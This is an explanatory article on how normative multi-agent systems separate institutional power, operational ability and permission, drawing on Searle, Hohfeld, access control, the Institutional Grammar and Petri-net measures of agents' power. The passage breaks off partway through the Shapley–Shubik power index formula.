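# Institutional and operational power in normative multi-agent systems

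## Institutional power, operational power and permission

A normative multi-agent system is a group of autonomous agents that interact under explicit norms, which they can break. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. A typical example is an online auction in which rival companies have each written their own bidding program. An agent in such a system can have two kinds of power. Its operational power, or ability, is what it can physically or technically bring about in its environment, such as sending a message, moving a crate or overwriting a file. Its institutional power is its capacity, under rules that the other agents accept, to change facts such as who owns the crate or who owes a payment for it.

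### Agents, norms and institutions

The definition requires that agents be able to break the norms. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* gives an earlier wording, from a 2005 workshop, in which agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms". This is a practical requirement for systems like those Artikis, Sergot and Pitt describe in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, whose members come from different developers, pursue conflicting goals and have inner workings that nobody else can inspect. Designers of such systems have to expect misbehaviour, so they have to describe what the agents ought to do separately from what they will do.

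Norms of this kind usually belong to an institution. Sociologists tend to reserve that word for large, lasting things such as governments, universities and legal systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes these as structures of roles, each with its own tasks and rules for carrying them out. Writers on multi-agent systems use the word more loosely. For Artikis and colleagues, an informal grouping can be an institution just as a legal system can, provided that acts have conventional effects within it. An auction house and a committee of five are both institutions in this sense.

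The American philosopher John Searle supplied the best-known account of those conventional effects. He distinguishes brute facts, which hold whether or not anybody has rules about them, from institutional facts, which hold only under an institution's rules. That a mallet hit the table is a brute fact, and that the meeting is closed is an institutional one. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle connects the two with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, for example, a knight's arrival on a certain square counts as check. The formula can be applied repeatedly. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as a promise, a promise of the right sort counts as a contract, and a contract of the right sort counts as getting married. Institutional facts depend on people continuing to accept them. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure,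 but a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people go on treating it as money.

Philosophers disagree about how much physical stuff an institutional fact needs. Searle at first held that there is always some, even if it is only a blip on a computer disk that counts as money. Barry Smith, in an exchange with Searle published as *The Construction of Social Reality*, objected that the blip does not count as money, because it only records money and nobody can spend it. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle grants that most money exists only as representations in bank records, and that a corporation comes into being without any object that counts as one. The distinction between a record and what it represents matters to the designer of a computer system. If a balance in a database represents a debt but is not itself the debt, then an intruder who overwrites the balance has shown an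 ability to change the record, though whether anybody now owes less depends on the bank's rules.

### Three senses of "can"

The question "Can she close the meeting?" can be about physical capability, institutional power or permission. Artikis and Pitt list these three readings in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, a tutorial for system builders.

Artikis and colleagues use the example of a committee that closes its meetings by banging a wooden mallet on the table. Anyone who can reach the table and lift the mallet has the ability to bang it. If the committee's rules empower the chair to close the meeting this way, the meeting closes when the chair bangs the mallet, but its status does not change when a guest does the same. Banging the mallet and closing the meeting are therefore different acts, even when one movement performs both. Artikis and colleagues call an act valid when its performer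 had the institutional power to perform it at that moment. The term removes an ambiguity in ordinary speech, where "she made a bid" may mean only that she raised her hand, or that the price actually went up.

Permission is what the norms allow an agent to do. Suppose the committee's standing orders forbid the chair to close the meeting before the last item on the agenda. A chair who bangs the mallet at item four has closed the meeting but broken a rule. Artikis and Pitt describe a similar case in a voting procedure modelled on Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of parliamentary procedure. The chair has the power to close a ballot as soon as voting is open, but has permission to do so only after more than ten units of time. If the chair closes the ballot early, it still closes, but the chair is exposed to a sanction, which leads to a penalty only if somebody objects.

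Artikis and colleagues find no fixed relationship between power and permission in general, though they mention societies in which an agent may do whatever it has the power to do, and stricter ones in which it may do that and nothing else. In *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich discuss an example of power without permission from canon law: a man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but is not allowed to exercise them. Smoking is an example of permission without power. In some places the norms permit it, but nobody needs an institutional power to smoke, because lighting a cigarette changes no institutional fact. For this reason, the designers of eFLINT, a language for writing norms that a computer can execute, wanted it to support both notions. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification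 language* (2025) points out that an actor who lacks permission does not necessarily lack power.

### Ability with and without institutional power

Permission aside, ability and institutional power can combine in four ways. In the simplest case, an agent has both. For example, a woman who owns a bicycle and has it with her sells it to a neighbour. She can hand over the bicycle and transfer its ownership, and in practice she does both without noticing that they are separate acts.

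The guest with the mallet has ability without power. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, loosely based on a dispute over a collection of Star Wars Lego. An owner leaves goods with a broker and empowers the broker to sell them. The broker then becomes insolvent and, on the paper's simplifying assumption, immediately loses that power. But the goods are still on the shelf, so the broker can go on handing them to customers and taking the money.

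Lacking institutional power matters more when an agent wants an institutional effect than when it wants a physical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a skilful surgeon who transplants hearts in a country where transplantation is illegal. The surgeon can operate without accreditation, and the patient's new heart still beats. The broker's customer is worse off because they wanted to own the box of Lego as well as have it, and ownership is an institutional fact.

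Power without ability is easier to overlook, because nothing happens. In the example as Marino and colleagues first set it up, the broker keeps the power to sell the goods until the owner terminates the arrangement or the broker goes bankrupt. A broker who sells the goods while solvent therefore still has full authority to sell them, even though they are no longer there. The same paper opens with a person who has a legal right to move freely in a building, but barriers prevent them from ever leaving it. This is a similar mismatch, but the right is not strictly an institutional power, because walking out of a building changes nobody's duties or property. The person has a permission, perhaps together with a claim that others should not obstruct them, and the barriers make it useless.

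Finally, a passer-by outside the locked committee room has neither ability nor power. She cannot reach the table, and even if she could, banging the mallet on it would not close the meeting. Most agents are in this position with respect to most acts. She would have to acquire ability and power separately. A key to the room would give her the ability to bang the mallet, and election as chair would give her the power to close the meeting with it. She needs both to end the meeting this way.

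Permission is independent of both institutional and operational power. A solvent broker with goods in stock and a valid mandate may still lack permission to sell before Friday because the broker promised the owner to wait.

### Hohfeld's two families of legal relations

Lawyers had worked out much of this before software existed. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that judges and scholars used the word "right" for four different things and drew bad conclusions as a result. He thought formal definitions were "always unsatisfactory, if not altogether useless", so he arranged eight positions by their correlatives (what the other party has whenever one party holds the position) and their opposites (what a party has when it lacks the position).

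| Position | What it amounts to | Correlative | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, or claim | Another person must do something, or refrain, for the holder's benefit | Duty | No-right |
| Privilege | The holder has no duty to do otherwise | No-right | Duty |
| Power | The holder can change a legal relation by a voluntary act | Liability | Disability |
| Immunity | Another person cannot change the holder's legal relation | Disability | Liability |

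The upper two rows concern conduct, and logicians call this family deontic. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to stay off. X has no duty to stay off, and so has the privilege of walking on the land. Permission belongs in this family because a privilege is roughly a permission held against a particular person.

The lower two rows concern changes in legal positions. If A posts B a letter offering to sell a piece of land for $10,000, B gains the power, on receiving it, to bind both of them to a sale by posting an acceptance. A then has a liability, which in Hohfeld's usage means only that B can change A's legal position, not that A is at fault. If the land is worth $15,000, Hohfeld reckons, B's power is worth about $5,000 even before A has any duty to transfer the land. Hohfeld argued that an innkeeper likewise has a liability, and that a duty to serve arises when a traveller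 turns up, applies properly and offers to pay. Other scholars thought that the innkeeper has a standing duty to serve every member of the public.

Institutional power belongs to this family, which logicians call potestative. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) describes what its members share as "norm-changing potential", or the lack of it in the case of disability. Institutional power fits closely but not perfectly, because Hohfeld wrote only about legal relations and institutional power can also exist outside the law, as when a committee empowers its chair.

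Hohfeld also separated all three senses of "can" in one example. X owns land and has contracted with Y not to sell it to Z. X still has the legal power to transfer the land to Z, so if X sells anyway, Z gets the land and X has breached the contract with Y. X presumably also has the physical power to do what a transfer requires, such as signing and delivering a deed. But X lacks the privilege of transferring the land to Z in relation to Y, although X has that privilege in relation to everyone else.

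Distinguishing physical from legal power still takes some care. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) defines legal power in a logic of agency whose symbol for "possible" traditionally means physically possible. The paper therefore has to answer the objection, supported by a citation to Hohfeld, that such a formula expresses physical rather than legal power.

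### The distinction in the work of Marino and colleagues

Two 2026 papers from a group at the University of Amsterdam bring these strands together. In one of them, *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish institutional powers, which make up the framework in which agents interact, from operational powers, which represent agents' physical abilities in an environment. They add that institutional powers may enable operational ones "by means of accepted social commitments". This could mean, for example, that a manager gains the ability to have a lorry loaded by signing a purchase order, if the warehouse staff have committed themselves to honouring signed orders. After this brief remark, they set institutional power aside for simplicity and measure only operational power. In the closing discussion, they concede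 that reducing one kind of power to the other is common but "fails to separate material from institutional aspects".

*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* keeps both institutional and operational power. Marino and colleagues call operational power "ability" and reserve "power" for the institutional kind, which they define as an agent's capacity, given by a legal or social framework, to change institutional facts through its acts. They also note that an agent needs a power in order to confer one. For example, the chair can close the meeting because the members had the power to elect a chair.

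### Overlapping names

Writers use several related terms, which are not all interchangeable. "Institutionalised power" is an older variant of "institutional power". "Legal power", "legal capacity" and "norms of competence" are the usual headings in jurisprudence, but Artikis and colleagues insist that the phenomenon is a feature of all organised interaction, and Hohfeld rejected "capacity" because it properly denotes the facts that give rise to a legal relation. "Normative power" can mislead because duties and permissions are also normative. Searle's "deontic powers" is more misleading because it includes duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon, whose deontic powers include the duty not to perform brain surgery without accreditation. "Social power" usually refers to relations between classes or groups, which can operate within an institution without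 appearing in its rules. For example, a rich donor to whom the chair always defers has considerable social power but no institutional power to close the meeting.

Not every act that presupposes an institution is an exercise of power. For example, nobody has a legal power to steal, even though theft makes no sense without ownership, as *Legal Power* observes.

Everyday software makes it easy to confuse permission with power. Sileno and colleagues note that in a typical database, giving a user permission for an operation is the same as giving the user power to perform it. A designer who expects the same of a normative system will assume that withdrawing the broker's mandate has stopped the sales, even though the broker still has the goods and the till. The designer may also give an agent a task and full authority for it, and discover only when the work fails that the agent lacked the means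 to do it.

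## Deciding whether institutional power needs its own model

Before writing any rules, a designer has to decide whether to model institutional power separately or treat it as part of something the system already records, such as permission or ability. Treating power as permission assumes that agents have the power to do whatever the norms allow, while treating it as ability assumes that whatever an agent manages to do takes institutional effect. Much working software relies on one of these assumptions, and for some of it the assumption is true.

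### The case for folding

The best argument against giving institutional power its own model comes from access control, which governs who may do what to which resource in a computer system. Sileno and colleagues give three examples. In the database system MySQL, an administrator uses a GRANT statement to give a user a privilege, such as deleting rows from a table. In XACML, a standard language for access policies, a rule that matches a request can have the effect "Permit". On an Apache web server, a line in the .htaccess configuration file can allow certain visitors in. In each case a single entry determines all three senses of "can". A user with the privilege may delete the row and is able to delete it, and once the command has run, the row is gone for everyone. If the administrator withdraws the privilege, the server rejects the command, so no forbidden deletion takes place for anyone to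 judge.

Security engineers have good reasons to build systems this way. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization* cites Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of denying access by default and granting it explicitly. If somebody forgets an entry, the system refuses a request rather than allowing a break-in. Teaching material from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona calls this a closed policy, under which the rules state only what users are allowed to do, so the list of permissions is also a complete list of what can happen.

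Folding also takes little computation, because the server checks a request by looking up an entry. Sileno and colleagues reason about powers and duties separately and run their rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming for search problems that can become very slow to solve as they grow.

The argument is strongest for a closed system. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues distinguish regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from regulation, which leaves agents able to violate a constraint but tries to discourage them from doing so. Anything inside the software can be regimented, so a bank can guarantee that an account is never overdrawn. The bank can only regulate what happens outside the software, where a customer can still write a cheque for more money than the account holds.

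Permission, power and ability coincide if everything of interest happens inside the software, the software blocks every unauthorised act, agents can carry out every act they have permission for, and nobody outside can contest the effect of an act once the software has executed it. A separate table of powers would then repeat the table of permissions line for line, and somebody would have to keep the two consistent.

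Such a system is barely normative, because its agents cannot break the rules. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint nobody can violate is more like a physical law than a norm. Most real systems combine rules that agents cannot break with rules that they can. The owner of an online market such as eBay hard-wires most of its conventions, but no market can prevent a seller from taking the money and failing to ship the goods. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* argues that, from a legal perspective, no system can prevent all violations by design. People interpret the same norm differently, norms conflict, and some duties require a user to do something that software cannot force.

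Even access control has gaps. The Portland State notes trace many authorisation bugs to teams that store permissions in a form that makes their hardest query slow to answer, then add a cache that falls out of sync with the policy. As a result, a user may still have access hours after their permission has ended.

The permission table also leaves out the power to change permissions. An administrator who issues a GRANT statement changes what somebody else may do, and so exercises a power in Hohfeld's sense. MySQL handles this with a separate privilege to grant privileges. That is enough until an administrator grants something that the company's rules gave them no authority to grant. The database will still apply the grant, and its tables won't show that the administrator lacked the authority to make it.

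### Cases that break the reduction

A former priest keeps his sacramental powers but may not use them, which shows that power can outlast permission. Sileno and colleagues use this case to support the point that permission and power can depend on different conditions, which they credit to the logician David Makinson and to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. Canon lawyers accordingly separate faults that invalidate a rite from faults that only make it illegal. *Sacrament and Ideology* (1983) gives marriage before a laicised priest as an example of the second kind.

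Suppose that a parish keeps its records in a system with a single yes-or-no entry for whether a priest may conduct a marriage. If the entry is "no", the system treats the couple as unmarried. If it is "yes", the system treats them as married, but it also treats the priest as having done nothing wrong. A clerk who has to register the marriage and also report the priest needs two entries. The same difficulty arises when a chair closes a ballot too early.

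Equating permission with power also fails for smoking, which is a permission without a power. A designer who equates the two has to list smoking among the powers of everyone in the building, so an auditor who counts powers to find out who can change the institution will get an inflated figure. The designer will also misjudge what a ban does, because people can still smoke after a no-smoking sign goes up, whereas withdrawing a database privilege stops the deletions.

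Fraud on digital markets is the hardest case for folding, because the setting looks so much like access control. Sileno and colleagues describe markets in which enforcement happens mainly in advance: the platform lets a transaction through only if it meets certain conditions. A fraudulent scheme, however, is a pattern of many transactions, and people usually recognise it only afterwards. Part of it may also take place off the platform. Suppose two traders agree by telephone to sell the same asset back and forth at rising prices, so that an outsider will overpay for it. Every sale passes the platform's checks, so the infrastructure makes the scheme possible even though it is prohibited.

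Treating power as permission fails here because the platform's approval of each sale does not make the scheme permissible. Treating power as ability also fails, because it implies that every sale the platform executed stands, when the market's rules might instead cancel the sales, or let them stand and fine the traders. The designer has to specify which of these happens, since neither a list of permissions nor a log of executed transactions does so.

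Institutional power is more likely to be confused with ability in software than among people. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* observes that a system technically able to act may do so wherever explicit controls are missing, whether or not anyone gave it the authority. Rules, professional norms and personal accountability help people keep ability and authority separate. A bookkeeper who knows the safe's combination does not usually conclude that she may spend the money. A list of the tools an AI agent can call does not include this distinction.

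### What a separate model can find

Apart from avoiding these errors, a designer who represents power separately can discover that a power is missing. Sileno and colleagues treat an institution as a single agent whose desires represent what the norms call for and whose abilities represent the powers it grants. One of their rules for what such an agent should want applies to an outcome that the institution does not oppose and that does not yet hold. If no available act would bring the outcome about, but some further act would create the means to do so, the institution should want that further act.

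They apply this to the freedom to marry. Given that the norms leave a person free to marry or not, and that an authority can create the power for that person to marry, their program derives that the authority should create that power. A permission table would contain only the entry "may marry: yes" and would look complete even if nobody had set up a procedure for a wedding to take effect.

An explicit freedom of this kind involves more than one entry. Other people must not interfere with the person's choice, and lower authorities must be unable to issue rules that override it. The person also needs a power to make the institution act, because only the institution can register a marriage and its inaction would amount to interference.

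When both the person and somebody else can bring about the marriage, the program correctly forbids the other party to do so, but it also wrongly forbids the person, because its rules do not distinguish legitimate actors from illegitimate ones. A model that separates power from permission therefore also needs to represent who holds the power.

### Knowing what the model leaves out

Role-based access control is a more ambitious version of the permission table. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as nurse or cashier, and then assigns people to the roles. Jones, Artikis and Pitt (2012), in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticise the role-based model that became the basis of an American national standard. The description of that model at first calls the role concept simple and explains it in terms of permissions alone. Soon afterwards it states that roles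 could represent "tasks, responsibilities and qualifications", and later that a role confers "authority and responsibility".

In practice, an agent can have a permission, a duty or an institutional power without having the others. A nurse may have permission to open the medicine cabinet, a duty to check it every evening and the power to accept a delivery on the hospital's behalf. The hospital could withdraw any one of these and leave the others in place. Jones and colleagues argue that later work on role-based access control would have gained considerably from starting with a precise model of roles.

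They are just as critical of a 2010 model by Oren, Luck and Miles that was intended to represent normative power. The model lists the agents who hold each power. For example, any professor can place a student under an obligation to write a conference paper. But it does not define what it means to be able to exercise a power, leaving that to the English gloss. A designer will have the same problem if they add a "power" column to a database without specifying which act exercises the power and what then changes.

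Jones and colleagues do not object to simplification, which they expect most working systems to need. They object to simplifying before anyone has described the thing being simplified, because nobody can then judge whether the finished system is close enough to it. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe the social phenomena in ordinary language, using terms such as "role" and "empowerment".
2. Turn the description into a formal one, in two phases. In the first phase the designer analyses the concepts as fully as necessary and ignores the cost of computing with them. In the second, the designer rewrites the analysis in a language that a computer can process efficiently, and may drop detail in doing so.
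3. Build the system from the second version, knowing what it omits and why.

Later phases can also affect earlier ones. The first phase can leave out how much time passes or how someone brings about a result, but an implementation usually cannot.

For the broker in the Lego case, the designer would record in the first phase that handing over the goods, transferring their ownership and having permission to sell before Friday depend on different conditions. In the second phase, the designer might merge power and permission for the broker's website if the site refuses every sale that the broker has no mandate or no permission to make, and if a sale on the site is final. If the designer writes down the merger and its conditions, the next developer will know what to undo when the broker opens a shop counter.

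The method takes time at the start, and for a small closed system the full analysis may only produce the permission table the designer would have written anyway. Jones and colleagues make a good case for the analysis with examples of models that went wrong, but the examples don't show how much of it a given project needs. For most projects, a one-page explanation of how the three notions differ and which of them the code merges would probably catch the worst errors.

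### Policies coded in the Institutional Grammar

Many designers start from an existing policy text. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) provides an established way to break such a text into parts, sorting institutional statements into rules, norms and shared strategies. Marino and colleagues point out that the grammar does not mention power, although Crawford and Ostrom list Hohfeld's 1913 article among their references. The grammar has a slot, called the Deontic, for words such as "must" and "may". Anyone who codes "The chair may close the meeting" will naturally put "may" in that slot, which records the chair's power as a permission.

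The revised grammar partly remedies this. In *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, Frantz and Siddiki (2020) keep the older kind of statement, which they call regulative, and add constitutive statements, which set up features of the institution such as positions, roles and what those roles make possible. A constitutive statement names the thing it establishes, the function that establishes it, and the context. It may also include the properties that make up that thing, a consequence if the function is unfulfilled, and a Modal, which marks the function as necessary or merely possible. According to *IG Parser* (2025), a software package for coding texts this way, constitutive statements cover institutional facts and acts as well as statuses such as rights.

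None of these components is called power, but the new form can express one. A coder could record that the chair's banging the mallet constitutes closing the meeting, and put the rule about unfinished agenda items in a separate regulative statement. Frantz and Siddiki also allow for statements that are both constitutive and regulative. The coder still has to notice that "may" in the original sentence confers a power, since a permission would be worded the same way. A designer who inherits a policy coded in the older grammar should therefore check, for every "may", whether the act would have had any effect without that provision.

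### A test for the designer

The following questions apply to a whole system or to one part of it. If the answer to any of them is yes, power needs its own entry there. Otherwise, treating power as part of permission is harmless.

1. **Can an agent do something forbidden anyway?** The designer should look outside the software too, at goods on shelves, cheques and telephone calls. If such acts are possible, somebody will have to decide whether they take effect.
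2. **Does a forbidden act ever take effect?** If it does, as when the chair closes the ballot early, the system has to record both the effect and the breach.
3. **Can somebody outside overturn what the system records?** If a court can declare a sale void, the entry in the database is only evidence of who owns the goods.
4. **Can an agent's authority change while its access stays the same?** The insolvent broker is an example.
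5. **Do agents appoint, authorise or dismiss one another?** Each of these acts is itself an exercise of power, and it may be invalid.

If one program updates a table of exchange rates, two others read it, and no contract depends on it, the answer to all five questions should be no. For an online auction between companies, every answer is yes. A winning bidder can refuse to pay. The auction's rules may let a bid stand even though the bidder broke a rule in making it, and a court can set the sale aside. A company authorises its program to bid, and can later withdraw that authority but forget to close the account.

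## Modelling and measuring what agents are able to do

A designer who models institutional power separately also needs a model of ability that leaves out authority. This model has to represent what each agent can do now, what it may become able to do later, and how much the process depends on that agent. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino et al.) builds such a model from Petri nets, a standard notation for processes, and uses it to calculate four scores of operational power.

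### A workflow as a Petri net

A Petri net consists of places, usually drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes. Places hold tokens, which stand for resources or conditions, and transitions stand for actions. Suppose a warehouse has to pick, pack and load an order. The net for this job is a chain of four places (order waiting, goods picked, crate packed, crate loaded) with the transitions "pick", "pack" and "load" between them. A single token starts in "order waiting". Firing "pick" removes it and puts a token in "goods picked". "Pack" then moves the job to "crate packed", and "load" moves it to "crate loaded".

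A marking states how many tokens each place holds. A transition is enabled, meaning that it can fire, when each of its input places holds enough tokens. One token is often enough, but the arcs of a net can carry weights. If a crate takes six bottles, the arc from the bottles to "pack" has a weight of six. Firing a transition t changes the number of tokens M(p) in a place p to

M′(p) = M(p) − W(p, t) + W(t, p)

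where W(p, t) is the number of tokens that t takes from p and W(t, p) is the number it puts there. A transition can also take a token and put it straight back, which is a convenient way to represent a tool. Driving a forklift requires the key but does not use it up.

Nets can also represent parallel work. A transition with two output places starts two branches, and a later transition with an input from each branch can fire only after both branches reach it. Whether a transition can fire depends only on its own input places, so the designer can describe one part of a process without tracking the state of the rest. Petri nets have long been used for this kind of work, and van der Aalst's *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* recommended them as a language for designing workflows as well as a tool for analysing them.

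### Who can act, and when

To represent agents as well as actions in the net, Marino and colleagues add an agent mapping, which lists the agents capable of firing each transition. In the warehouse, agents 1, 2 and 3 can all pick and pack, but only agent 1 can drive the forklift, so the mapping lists all three agents for "pick" and "pack" and only agent 1 for "load".

In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino and colleagues say that an agent can bring about a transition at a marking if the agent mapping lists the agent for that transition and the transition is enabled at that marking. Agent 1 therefore cannot load the crate while it is still unpacked, even though the mapping lists that agent for loading. Philosophers similarly distinguish general from specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, a trained tennis player standing at the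 service line has the specific ability to serve, while an equally good player miles from any court has only the general ability. The agent mapping is roughly a record of general abilities, and the marking determines which of them an agent can use.

The mapping never changes while the process runs. *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, instead treats an agent's physical ability as a physical fact that somebody can change. If I grab John's arm, John loses the ability to raise it. The logic can also express that one agent is able to give another an ability. To represent such changes in a Petri net with a fixed mapping, the designer has to model the ability as a token, such as the forklift key, that other transitions can take away.

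The consignment example has five transitions: the owner instructs the broker, the owner terminates the arrangement, the creditor declares the broker bankrupt, the creditor then seizes the goods, and the broker sells the goods. The broker cannot sell until the owner gives the instruction. After that, the broker can sell as long as the tokens for the mandate and the goods remain in place. Selling consumes the goods token, so the broker cannot sell twice.

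Marino and colleagues also define realisability. A transition is realisable at a marking if some sequence of firings leads from that marking to one that enables the transition. In the consignment example, selling is realisable at the start, although the broker cannot do it yet. It is no longer realisable once the broker has sold the goods or the creditor has seized them.

Realisability is a weak condition because the sequence of firings may include acts by anyone. The broker, for example, needs the owner's instruction but cannot make the owner give it. Marino and colleagues say that realisability means only that the power could be exercised in the future, not that the agent can ensure this.

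Checking such properties can also take a great deal of computation. If the number of tokens in each place has an upper limit, the net has finitely many markings and a program can in principle check them all, but there may be very many. A related property is soundness, which means that a workflow can still finish from every marking it might reach. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* that deciding classical soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the net.

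### The conditions for atomic power

Marino and colleagues use "atomic power" for power over a single action and its immediate outcome. An agent has it when several conditions hold, here applied to packing a crate:

- Sufficiency: if the agent packs, a packed crate results.
- Usability: the agent is in a position to pack, because the picked goods are there.
- Opportunity: the outcome does not hold already.
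- Counterfactuality: without the packing, there would be no packed crate.

Two further properties are matters of degree. Strength is how much of the outcome one action produces, such as the number of crates. Reliability is the probability that the action succeeds, which makes sufficiency a matter of degree too.

A single enabled transition with one input and one output meets all four conditions almost automatically, though opportunity needs some care. If tokens can accumulate in a place, one more packed crate is always a new outcome, but if the place represents a condition such as "the door is open", opening the door again achieves nothing.

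Counterfactuality is harder to apply to agents. The paper's test is whether any other enabled transition could produce the same outcome, so it establishes that the action is necessary, but not that a particular agent is. If three agents can pack the crate, one of them must do it for the crate to be packed, but the other two could manage without any given one.

Marino and colleagues distinguish actions that fail because no agent commits to them from actions that fail even though an agent has committed to them. Their measures exclude the first kind of failure by assuming that agents fire every transition as soon as it is enabled. The scores below therefore describe a team that takes every opportunity its design offers, and do not forecast how a team would perform if its agents refused work. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* drops the assumption that agents always act when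 they can, because norms would have little to regulate if agents could not hold back.

A net can represent an unreliable action with separate transitions for success and failure. If an action fails two times out of three, the designer can replace it with one success transition and two failure transitions, exactly one of which fires. This works well for calculating probabilities, but it causes a problem when combined with the plain definition of ability. Under that definition, the agent "can" succeed because it is on the list for the success transition and that transition is enabled, however unlikely success is.

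### What an agent can ensure

Logicians noticed this problem much earlier. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Most people would deny that the player has the ability to do it. Kenny's second example is harder to reconcile with defining ability as a kind of possibility. Given a face-down pack of cards, I can pick a card that is either red or black, but I cannot pick a red one on request, nor a black one. If "red or black" is possible in the ordinary sense, then at least one of the two colours is possible, but being able to pick "red or black" does not mean being able to pick either colour on request.

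Mark Brown replied by evaluating ability over sets of possible outcomes instead of single outcomes. In *On the logic of ability* (1988), an agent can bring about A if A is true in every world of some relevant cluster of possible worlds. Roughly, each cluster contains everything that might happen if the agent took a certain course of action. If the agent draws a card, the cluster includes worlds where the card is red and worlds where it is black. "Red or black" is true in all of them, so the agent can ensure it, but it cannot ensure either colour. Marino and colleagues cite this work as background for the conditions of atomic power, along with *Disentangling deontic positions and abilities* (2020), whose logic has ability as a primitive operator.

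Brown's analysis concerns one agent. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) extended the idea to groups that act at the same time as others. In Pauly's coalition logic, the formula [C]φ means that the members of coalition C have a combination of strategies that makes φ true whatever strategies everyone else chooses.

Being able to guarantee an outcome is a stronger condition than realisability, as the consignment example shows. The owner can instruct the broker and the broker can sell, so together they can complete a sale. But they cannot guarantee one, because the creditor may declare the broker bankrupt and seize the goods first. The designer would have to change the process to give them that guarantee, for instance by making seizure impossible once the owner has given the instruction.

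Coalition logic usually makes assumptions that workflows modelled as Petri nets can violate. Pauly assumes that agents always have a move available, but a finished workflow has none. Standard models also assume that any individual choices can be combined, but two agents cannot use the same forklift key at once. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops both assumptions, as well as the assumption that a joint choice by all agents has only one result, so it is a better starting point for workflows.

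### Usability and gatekeeper scores

The four scores compare agents within one workflow. Two of them depend on the order in which actions can happen.

The usability index divides the credit for each action among the agents capable of it. If three agents can pick, each gets 1/3 of a point for picking, and if only agent 1 can load, it gets the whole point for loading. The index averages an agent's credit over every firing sequence from the start that never returns to an earlier marking, including sequences that stop halfway.

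The warehouse example, with loading reserved for agent 1, has the same structure as a test case that Marino and colleagues call Bottleneck. There are three sequences, since the work may have got as far as picking, packing or loading. The credits below are averages per action:

| Sequence | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pick, pack | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pick, pack, load | 5/9 | 2/9 |
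| Average | 11/27, or 0.407 | 8/27, or 0.296 |

Marino and colleagues report these figures, but their printed formula gives 0.889 for agent 1 and 0.556 for each of the others, because it adds up the credit in each sequence without dividing by the sequence's length. An implementation needs to divide by the length to reproduce the reported figures. uva-cci's *Power-Index Analysis of Petri-Net Multi-Agent Workflows*, the documentation for the paper's code, confirms that partial sequences count but doesn't mention the division.

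As Marino and colleagues say, the index detects the concentration of power at the end of this workflow, but only weakly. If the action reserved for agent 1 were picking instead of loading, agent 1 would score 0.741, even though it is equally indispensable either way. The index gives higher scores to agents who act early because the first action occurs in all three sequences and the last in only one.

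The second kind of workflow contains parallel branches. In a warehouse, for example, an agent opens an order, one branch prints a label while the other packs the crate, and then an agent attaches the label. In the version called Skewed, all three agents can open the order and attach the label, agents 1 and 2 can print, and only agent 3 can pack. The reported usability scores are 0.299 for agents 1 and 2 and 0.403 for agent 3. Reproducing these scores requires counting the opening step twice, once for each sequence in which the branches can run. Counting it once, following a literal reading of the definition, gives 0.294 and 0.413, so two implementations of the index could produce slightly different scores.

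The gatekeeper index uses dominators, a concept from the analysis of computer programs. One action dominates another if every path from the start to the second goes through the first, and the nearest such action is the immediate dominator. In the three-step sequence, picking immediately dominates packing, packing immediately dominates loading, and loading dominates nothing. An agent gets credit for each action it can perform, in proportion to the number of actions that action immediately dominates. This credit is again divided among the agents able to perform the action. The reported scores are rescaled to add up to one.

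In Bottleneck, every agent scores 1/3 on the gatekeeper index, including the one without whom no crate leaves the warehouse. Loading adds nothing to an agent's score because nothing comes after it, so the index does not detect a bottleneck at the end of a process.

Skewed also gives 1/3 each, but for a different reason. A path through the diagram can reach "attach the label" through printing alone or packing alone, so neither branch dominates it. But in the Petri net, attaching the label requires tokens from both branches. The index treats these two mandatory branches as alternatives, so it does not reflect that agent 3 is the only packer.

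### Coalitions able to finish the workflow

The remaining two scores come from the study of voting, where the number of votes a member holds can be a poor guide to its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes the original rules of the Council of the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12. Luxembourg's vote never made a difference, because the other countries' votes in favour always added up to an even number, which was either at least 12 or at most ten.

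Marino and colleagues apply the same reasoning to workflows. A coalition of agents wins if at least one firing sequence reaches the final marking using only actions that at least one member can perform. A power index measures how often an agent turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order. An agent's score is the probability that its arrival makes the coalition winning. For n agents, this is

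φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

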